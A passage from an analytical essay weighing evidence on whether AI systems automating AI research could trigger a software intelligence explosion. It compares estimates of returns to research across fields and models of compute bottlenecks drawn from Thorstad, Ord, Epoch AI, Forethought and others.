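Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against a much stronger claim than self-sustaining acceleration. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above that of the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and objects only to the assumptions about growth. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. That standard is fair for growth through many orders of magnitude, but it is less of an obstacle to the claim that AI progress might speed up for a few years.

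Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. For example, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. He is right, and the Jones model has the same implication, since replacing people with AI changes L but not β.

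Thorstad also argues that even a small rate of diminishing returns becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. But the number of researchers compounds too. At r = 2 and λ = 1, twenty doublings of efficiency make progress about a thousand times harder, but they also let the same chips run about a million times as many researchers, so progress ends up about a thousand times faster. Compounding supports Thorstad's argument only if r is below 1 or falls below 1 as ideas run out.

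Thorstad also criticises two well-known arguments for rapid growth. One, from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that a designer who becomes more intelligent gets proportionally better at building intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this by citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was but no better at inventing computers. Both objections are good, and Chalmers's thesis needs evidence from later in the field's history.

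The other argument comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the effort that goes into improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He suggested that computing power had doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as fast as the system improves. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, because Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density came to need eighteen times as much research as before.

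This correction is right, but Thorstad is wrong that it reverses the conclusion. At one doubling every two years, density rose more than a millionfold between 1971 and 2014. Effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but effort per unit of density, the measure in Bostrom's definition, fell more than ten-thousandfold. If chips had supplied the research effort in proportion to their density, progress would still have accelerated, though less steeply than Bostrom's version implies.

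Thorstad's better reply is that chip density is not intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the computation, a loop that multiplies computation may look much less impressive when measured by ability.

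Part of this depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that the Elo ratings used for chess and Go players are logarithms of a player's strength. If a player's rating rises by a fixed number of points each year, their odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by a constant factor each year, so the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Elo ratings can't show which scale matters for doing research.

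But Thorstad's objection does limit what the simple version of the loop can show. In the Jones model with L = C × A, efficiency gains add researchers without making any of them cleverer. Ord calls this a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He treats it as a lower bound, because a company could also use its gains to build smarter systems. Even so, a million copies of an ordinary researcher may never have an idea that one brilliant colleague would. Cunningham and colleagues add that acceleration could stay narrow. AI might keep getting better at improving algorithms, which a computer can check quickly, without getting much better at work that depends on scarce data or hard-to-verify judgments.

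Thorstad's remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mines, factories and power stations also take years to build. A loop that runs on existing chips does not need new factories at first, though it may need more computing power for experiments than better software can free up. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into every year.

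### The time it takes to go round

The equation behind the table implicitly assumes that each gain starts improving research immediately. In practice, people or AIs first have to design a new system, train it, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term biologists use for populations and epidemics.

If every generation takes at least a certain time, however short, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each makes a finite improvement, so efficiency cannot become infinite by then, even if every generation squares the efficiency of the one before. Ord proves that infinite growth by a fixed date requires both that the gains add up without limit and that generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Generation times that shrink by 10 per cent at each step would meet the second requirement,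 but times that fell to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original would not.

In the r = 2 example, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours. If each generation doubled efficiency once and took at least a month to develop, doublings would stop getting faster after the sixth, about 18 months in, and efficiency would then double every month. This limit prevents efficiency from becoming infinite, but efficiency would still be about 4,000 times higher after two years than at the start, and people living through those years would hardly notice the difference.

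Ord thinks a plausible path is steady growth at human speed, then acceleration, then steady growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. He doubts that generation times could come anywhere near zero. An AI might take only seconds to rewrite the software that organises its own work, but such short loops cover a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon. Better ways of training a model take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

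Elasticities can change as AI improves, so Ord would treat a total above 1 today as only limited evidence that an explosion is coming, and a total below 1 as only limited evidence against one. He would also want to know which way the total was moving and how much shorter generation times could get. Close to the threshold, small differences lead to completely different futures, and the available measurements are rough. Cunningham and colleagues use a working figure of 1 for r in AI software, which is exactly at the threshold. In the worked example, a thousandfold gain would be 27 years away if r were 0.7 and 20 months away if r were 2.

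## Whether ideas get harder to find as fast in AI software

The feedback loop in which AI improves its own researchers speeds up or dies away depending on r, the returns to research. The choice of reference class matters most in estimating r. No one has yet observed AI doing all of its own research, but a forecaster can use the r of any field with long records of its researchers and results. These values differ enormously between fields.

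After a field's productivity doubles, it needs 2^(1/r) times as much research to keep improving at the same rate. That is about ten times as much at the US economy's r of about 0.3, twice as much at an r of 1, and only 15 per cent more at the r of 5 for computer chips. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. If AI software behaved like average American R&D, this would be only a fifth of the increase needed, and progress would slow to about a fifth of its former rate (assuming that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress). If it behaved like chips, doubling the researchers would be more than enough, and progress would run about 1.7 times as fast.

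### The record outside AI

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by the number of researchers its budget could hire. In the US economy, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. Many economic models instead assume that it stays constant, so that a team of fixed size could keep a field growing at a fixed rate forever.

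The national figure alone doesn't prove that ideas get harder to find. A growing economy keeps adding products, so the total number of researchers can rise while the number working on each product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual products and diseases.

US yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing at a fairly steady 1.5 per cent a year. But research into better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, or about fivefold if research on weeds and pests is included. Corn's r is 0.14 counting only seed research and 0.22 counting weed and pest research too, so corn is a worse field for a self-improvement loop than the economy as a whole. Cotton, on the broader count, is the only case in the study in which research productivity rose.

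The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has shown little trend, while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. A count of drugs gives a breakthrough and a minor variant equal weight, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 this had fallen to just over one. These cases don't give an estimate of r, because life expectancy rises by a fairly constant number of years per decade, not by a constant percentage, and r compares percentage changes.

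Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014 and research effort by 6.8 per cent, so r is about 5 (35 ÷ 6.8). The effort figure adds up R&D at 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research went into semiconductors. Other ways of counting effort put r between 4.6 and 7.3. Even Intel's research alone, which grew by 13.6 per cent a year, gives 2.6.

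Listed companies fall in between. Bloom and colleagues followed several hundred of them over three decades, and their figures imply an r of 0.6 to 1.1, depending on whether growth is measured by sales, staff, market value or sales per worker. These values are probably too high, because the sample leaves out decades in which a company shrank and because a company can raise its sales without inventing anything.

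### Chess engines and other software

None of these fields is software. Before Ege Erdil co-wrote the essay on R&D's small share of growth, he, Besiroglu and Ho studied the closest available substitutes for AI software. Their 2024 paper, *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the Jones model to several kinds of program. The best data came from Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers have improved continuously since 2013.

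Stockfish's developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains, and they also know how many the engine gains from extra thinking time. Doubling computing time adds about 99 points, so a version 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests the project runs each day on proposed changes. They had 255 measurements of efficiency and chose a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, because the engine improved sharply in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

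The result was an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error above the estimate, so there is roughly one chance in eight that the true value is above 1, if the errors are normally distributed and the model is right. Both components of r are small. λ, which measures how well research divides among many workers, is 0.39, so doubling the tests speeds progress by only 31 per cent. β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.48. With these values a loop would slow down very gradually, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 6 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling took six months, the tenth would take about ten months, and efficiency would still rise a thousandfold in under seven years.

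The chess estimate is unusual in measuring research effort only by the number of experiments, without counting people. It is therefore direct evidence of how progress responds to more testing, which takes computing power, but only indirect evidence of how progress would respond to more people or AIs having ideas.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over some years, which is too little data for ordinary statistics. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values and narrows it using data. Their starting range for r was very wide, from about 0.03 to 37, and each kind of software supplied only one observation. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject, using OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications.

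| Field | r | Range | Research needed after each doubling to keep the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 0.14 or 0.22 | by definition of research | 147 or 23 times |
| US economy | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.32 | about 10 times |
| Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 2.3 times |
| Linear programming (finding the cheapest plan within given limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.9 times |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.6 times |
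| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.5 times |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 1.2 times |
| Chip density | 5 | 2.6 to 7.3 | 1.15 times |

The ranges for software are 90 per cent intervals, and the range for chess is calculated from the estimate's standard error. The other ranges show how the estimates change with the data or the method.

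Every central estimate of r for software is well above the economy's 0.3, and the lowest, for chess, is about three and a half standard errors above it. This is decent evidence against applying the economy-wide figure to software, but much weaker evidence that r is above 1. The SAT solver estimate is the least reliable, though it looks like the strongest case for acceleration. For its rate of progress, Erdil and colleagues combined the two-year doubling of chips with a published remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

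Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the paper for general readers, adds that the numbers do not all measure the same thing. A loop needs AI researchers that cost less to run, but the vision figure measures how much computation it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how many trials a system needs to learn a task. Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because the chess data are the best. The summary calls it "very plausible" that returns to software research exceed 1 in some fields, but does not consider the data strong evidence that software alone could produce runaway growth. Erdil later took a similar view with Matthew Barnett.

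### How fast AI software improves

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew a more confident conclusion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They asked whether AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If it has, r is probably above 1.

The pace of improvement varies widely across areas of AI. The computation needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation it halved every four to six months, and for the board game Go every four months, though these estimates are rougher and cover shorter periods. For large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, it halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of five to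 14 months. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on the language model figure, because these models are the most likely basis for an automated researcher and the data on them are better.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the eight-month figure, which leaves out improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning it for particular work, writing better instructions for it or connecting it to other software. Individual improvements of this kind often help as much as five times the training computation would have. The price of running a model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for part of that. They choose a doubling time of six months, between these two figures, which means that efficiency quadruples every year. They add that some of the most useful advances give models new abilities, which no measure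 of efficiency captures.

If efficiency quadruples every year, r is above 1 as long as research effort grows less than fourfold a year. Estimates of staff growth at the leading laboratories range from twofold to threefold a year, which would put r between 2.0 and 1.3. But this conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment, because r is 0.95 with the unadjusted doubling time of eight months and threefold staff growth.

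### A ratio of two growth rates

This comparison has an exact form. In a field that has been growing steadily, the growth rate of efficiency equals r times the growth rate of research effort, so r is the first rate divided by the second. Cunningham and colleagues use this shortcut to get their working value for AI software. They take efficiency to triple each year. For research effort they have two main clues, which are the twofold to threefold growth in laboratory staff and a 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI chips, and they assume that effort as a whole also triples. Natural logarithms turn yearly multiples into growth rates, so the sum is:

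r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

The answer is exactly at the threshold only because both estimates happen to be three. Cunningham and colleagues list other published rates of algorithmic progress, and the same calculation works for each.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it measures | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Main training run, small models | 0.58 | 0.37 |
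| 2.5 times | Main training run, largest models | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Main training run, language models | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| 4 times | Forethought's six-month doubling | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 10 times | All stages of development, newer estimate | 3.32 | 2.10 |

The results range from far below the threshold to far above it. The rows that cover all stages of development are the most relevant to a loop, because an AI researcher's ability depends on the finished system, not only on its main training run. The results in these rows are all above 1, but they are also the hardest to check, because companies have published little since 2024 about the computation used to develop their models.

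Cunningham and colleagues also point to a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work counts as research effort, effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and the ratio would fall until progress sped up to match. The shortcut also strictly needs both numbers to come from the same years, but the staff figures cover 2022 to 2025, while the threefold rate of progress comes from a 2024 study of the years before its publication.

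Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input gives an accurate r only for a field that has settled into its long-run pace, which is the method's biggest weakness. The efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish grew by 55 per cent a year and its tests by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues obtained from the full history. With an r of 0.83, tests growing at 23 per cent a year could sustain progress of only about 19 per cent. Stockfish improved much faster than that, presumably because it started with many easy improvements still to make, so the ratio overstates the returns to research.

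### Dividing the credit

The main difficulties lie in the data, and more careful statistics would not remove them. Research effort is hard to count in any field. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't construct a series covering all the research that had contributed to it, from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs. In a young field like AI, a narrow count of researchers may grow much faster than a wide one because it starts from almost nobody, and faster growth in effort means a lower r. Spending can also mislead, since companies that compete for the same few experts can double their wage bills without doubling their research. Laboratories also hire more people when a line of work is going well, so some of the apparent effect of research on progress may actually be an effect of progress on research.

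The economy-wide figure has the same problems, and people who use it as the cautious default often overlook them. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' US data, they got an r of 0.25, close to the published paper's 0.32. But they could not rule out, at the usual significance level, that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. An economist who is already sure that research drives productivity can trust the 0.25 fairly well, but the data alone do not establish it.

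The results of AI research are even harder to measure, because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Analysts estimate how much extra training computation should have improved a model and attribute the rest of the improvement to better software. Economists also calculate TFP by subtraction, and mistakes about computation end up in the software figure just as mistakes about capital end up in TFP.

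The subtraction assumes that a software improvement is worth the same at every scale, and the first two rows of the table suggest otherwise, with progress at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. While T keeps growing, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. If T stops growing, capability cannot rise above T², however good the algorithms become. The historical record would then show rapid software progress, but a loop of AI improving AI on a fixed stock of chips would soon stall. A less pessimistic explanation is that laboratories looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year, and would have found other methods if chips had been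 scarce.

The worst problem in estimating r is that staff and computing power grew together. Researchers used the new chips to run more experiments, so the record is equally consistent with nearly all the improvements coming from researchers' work and with most of them coming from the extra experiments. The shortcut estimates how software progress responds when both inputs rise at once. A software intelligence explosion would raise only the number of researchers, and their separate contribution cannot be estimated from a history in which the two inputs grew almost in step.

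### Corn, chips or neither

If AI software had the economy's r of 0.3, research effort tripling every year would improve it by a factor of about 1.4 a year in the long run. Every published estimate of its progress is higher, and most are much higher. To defend the economy-wide value, one has to argue that most of the measured progress is temporary, as it seems to have been in chess, or that it would vanish without ever larger training runs.

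The first argument matters because correcting an error as large as the one in chess would lower the estimate of r for AI from 1 to about a third, which is the economy's figure. But if r were a third while effort and efficiency both tripled each year, the Jones model implies that the growth rate of efficiency would more than halve within a year, even with a λ as low as the one for chess. In chess, the slowdown would have been only about a sixth a year, because the engine's efficiency and its testing were growing far more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical pace of AI software progress as smooth and steady, which is hard to reconcile with an r of a third unless λ is extremely small.

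The second argument is stronger. Measurements of progress at several scales could test it, but few exist. It also concerns software's dependence on computing power, and gives no reason to expect AI to resemble farming in other ways.

AI efficiency looks more like chip density than corn yields in how many times it can double. Corn yields doubled once in 55 years, whereas chip density doubled about 21 times in 43, and the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years. A quantity that can double so many times probably uses up less of its potential with each doubling. But AI research effort has grown about 16 times as fast as chip research effort did, while AI efficiency has grown about three times as fast as chip density. Chipmakers needed 15 per cent more research after each doubling to keep up their pace, and AI laboratories seem to need to roughly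 double theirs.

An r between 0.5 and 2, with a middle value of about 1, fits the evidence on chess, vision and language models. That middle value is roughly three times the figure for the whole economy and a fifth of the figure for chips, so AI software belongs in neither group. Using the economy-wide figure to predict that the loop will die out therefore probably underestimates r, and using the figure for chips probably overestimates it.

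r may also change over time. Cancer research became more productive for about a decade after 1975 before a long decline, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. The estimates for language models mostly cover the first decade of heavy investment in the field, when ideas may have been easier to find than they will be later.

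## Compute, experiments and time as limits on automated research

A software intelligence explosion would add researchers who had to test their ideas on the same chips as before, so each additional researcher may contribute less and less. Similarly, a bakery with one oven can sell more bread by hiring a second baker, who shapes the next batch while the first watches the oven. A tenth baker adds almost nothing, because the oven is already full all day.

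An AI company uses its chips in three ways, and Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage in each as a separate bottleneck. Inference compute runs the AI systems that do the research, experimental compute tests their ideas, and training compute produces the next model. When the stock of chips is fixed, a company can give more chips to one use only by taking them from another.

### A ceiling on speed

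The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep costs down will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits the whole. The standard formula keeps σ the same at every mix of inputs:

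research speed = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C is the compute available for research and L is the amount of thinking that people and AIs do. Both are set to 1 at today's amounts, so research speed also starts at 1. The weight a measures how much compute matters at the start. If a is 0.5, 1 per cent more compute speeds research up by half a per cent, and so does 1 per cent more thinking.

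When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With C fixed at 1, research speed then approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ). Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.43. With that value and equal weights, the ceiling is 0.5^(1/−0.43), or about 5, so an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make research at most about five times faster. The ceiling is 32 if ρ is −0.2, and there is no ceiling if ρ is 0.

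| Thinking, as a multiple of today's | Speed at σ = 0.7 (ρ = −0.43) | Speed at σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Speed at σ = 1 (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no ceiling |

The three columns differ little in the first row and enormously in the last, so a company that had just automated its research might not be able to tell which one it was in. (The speeds make no allowance for duplicated work or for ideas getting harder to find.)

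The feedback loop weakens long before research reaches the ceiling. Progress accelerates by itself only while r × s, the returns to research times AI labour's share of research effort, is above 1. With equal weights, s starts at one half, so r must exceed 2 even at the start. At a σ of 0.7, s falls to 0.27 by the time AI labour has grown tenfold, so r would have to be above 3.7, which is higher than the central estimate for any kind of software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive more generally that with fixed compute and σ below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

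### Borrowing a number from factories

Erdil and Barnett's essay for Epoch AI uses the manufacturing figure because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. They argue that research takes data as well as thought, and that in AI much of the data comes from experiments. Among the kinds of software they had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but accept that it cannot show whether more thinking could replace them. An earlier Epoch AI article suggested that better hardware contributes to software progress by letting researchers try more complicated ideas, some of which turn out to make software more efficient.

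Inputs complement one another in many other industries, and Erdil and Barnett give manufacturing as an example. They conclude that a σ of 0.7 would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. They don't show the calculation, but the fall in s to 0.27 gives the same result for any r below 3.7.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that researchers have already automated much of their own work. Programmers stopped writing many routines by hand once specialised libraries existed, then began using language models to write code, and laboratories bought labour-saving equipment. Science did not speed up dramatically, which is consistent with the remaining tasks holding up the rest. Jones and Tonetti describe the same pattern in the whole economy as "weak links". In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research, and growth accelerates. But output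 is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19 per cent higher in 2060, because people still do some tasks. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that this kind of evidence concerns the tasks within research and does little to show how well thinking can replace experiments.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, those values imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. He gives seven reasons for treating these estimates as only a weak guide to AI research.

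The estimates themselves are hard to make in any industry, and they often come from settings where the amount of labour per unit of capital varies only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would increase labour many thousands of times, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Economists like it partly because its mathematics is convenient. This objection is sound, but it counts against confident predictions on both sides, since the formula might also be too optimistic that far from the data.

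Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because production methods take time to adapt. A factory that suddenly gets many more workers cannot use them well at first, but over the years people invent methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, so that the long-run value of ρ, close to 0, would apply almost immediately. But factory owners also bought different machines over the decades, whereas AI researchers in a software explosion would have only the chips they started with. Davidson mentions an extreme case in which countless AIs do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so that thought replaces compute completely. He doesn't think it practical, and it would not help on a fixed stock of chips, because the AIs doing the arithmetic would need chips too.

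The economic estimates count workers, but automated researchers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. The median guess was that AI progress would go six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, better researchers alone could speed up progress by more than the fivefold limit that the manufacturing figure implies.

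Davidson also thinks the ceilings are too low. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller sizes, stop the unpromising ones early and improve every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory has far less room for such gains. He adds that the formula assumes a single bottleneck can stop all progress, although a company could pursue several routes to better AI and need only one to succeed. These are judgements, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

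Davidson's most important argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs double, compute is no longer a fixed input, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. Sceptics answer that experiments are informative only if they use some minimum share of the compute of the largest training run, such as 1 per cent. More efficient algorithms do not increase the number of such experiments, because a company will also use those algorithms to make its largest model more capable, and the models used in experiments have to become more capable too. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs have grown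 faster than the total stock of AI chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, software progress would have slowed.

He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would not stop an explosion in its early stages. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a different objection to the formula in comments on the essay's forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He imagines an AI company with today's chips and a single slow researcher called Bob. Someone there could use a ρ of −0.4 to calculate that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress only a few times, yet real companies already progress far faster than Bob would. Greenblatt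 adds that the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in thirteen years, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, he argues, one of them should have become a hard limit by now.

Davidson accepted this objection to the version of the formula that uses raw compute, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he thinks the objection is weaker if the second input is the number of large experiments. He guesses that this number has fallen slightly in a decade, while labour has grown about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. At a ρ of −0.4, that increase in labour would leave researchers short of compute but still able to do useful work, which he finds roughly realistic. So the record fits either view, and the disagreement is about whether researchers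 can learn what they need from small experiments.

### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and how companies responded should show how well compute and researchers substitute for each other. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Staff numbers came from a business database, and pay came from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. They measured the price of compute by the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

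Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of research compute. The news site The Information reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, and they call the result the coarsest of their variables.

They then fitted the formula in two ways. With compute and labour as the inputs, σ was 2.58, which means the two substitute easily for each other. With large experiments and labour as the inputs, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

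The answers differ because an hour of computing became cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute as its hourly price fell, which is what buyers do when they can replace an expensive input with a cheaper one. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size rose faster than researchers' pay. By that measure, compute was getting more expensive and companies still spent a growing share on it, as buyers do when they can't manage without an input.

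Both estimates have serious weaknesses. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in the data, so the data can't be used to learn how well researchers replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation, which probably helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

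The estimate of 2.58 is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute in another way. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Still, with equal weights it would allow research to speed up about 300 times, so a σ slightly below 1 is a very mild limit in practice. The manufacturing figure of 0.7 lies between the two main estimates, and the study gives little reason to keep or drop it.

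### How much compute matters today

Davidson assumes equal weights throughout and calls the weight less important for his purposes than ρ. In fact the ceiling depends on it just as strongly:

| σ (ρ) | Ceiling if compute's weight is 1/3 | Ceiling at 1/2 | Ceiling at 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (−1) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 (−0.43) | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 (−0.1) | about 59,000 | 1,024 | 58 |

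Davidson gives researchers and compute equal weight because companies offer very high salaries to the best researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless at the margin. This rules out extreme weights, but it doesn't show whether an input's weight is closer to a third or two thirds.

Greenblatt's rough estimate, based on his own guesses and some informal poll questions, is that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. If σ is 1, this makes research effort proportional to compute^0.4 × labour^0.6, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. Labour's exponent, s, is then 0.6, and the loop accelerates if r is above about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6). Greenblatt assumes that compute has grown about fourfold a year and research labour 1.6-fold, after an adjustment for quality and duplication, while software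 has improved three- to fourfold. If software improved 3.5-fold a year, r is 1.5 and r × s is 0.9. If it improved fourfold, r × s is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold of 1. If a tenth of the compute made researchers three times slower, r × s would be about 0.7 with 3.5-fold software growth.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives compute a larger weight, equal to its share of the research budget. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59 to 75 per cent of AI companies' research spending, and settle on about two thirds. Labour's weight is then one third, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 3. They estimate that OpenAI's r between 2022 and 2025 was about 0.95, which falls to 0.32 when multiplied by a third. The r of the whole American economy is also 0.32, but it too would shrink if it accounted for the equipment and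 buildings used in ordinary research.

Spending shares are an imperfect guide because companies may buy chips ahead of need or for several purposes at once, and informal polls are no better. But the loop accelerates only if r exceeds 1.7 on one estimate and 3 on the other, and the middle of the range for AI software is about 1. Unless software gains also reduce the compute that important experiments need, automating AI research on fixed chips will most likely produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

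The burst could still be large. Suppose automation multiplies the thinking done in a company by 100 overnight, and Ho and Whitfill's figures hold, with twice the research effort producing twice the progress. Research would speed up by about 4.6 times at first (the cube root of 100). Software efficiency, which now roughly triples each year, would rise about ninefold in the first year. In the second year it would rise only a little more than twofold, less than it does today, because ideas would be harder to find and the company would have no new chips.

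### Gains that need large models

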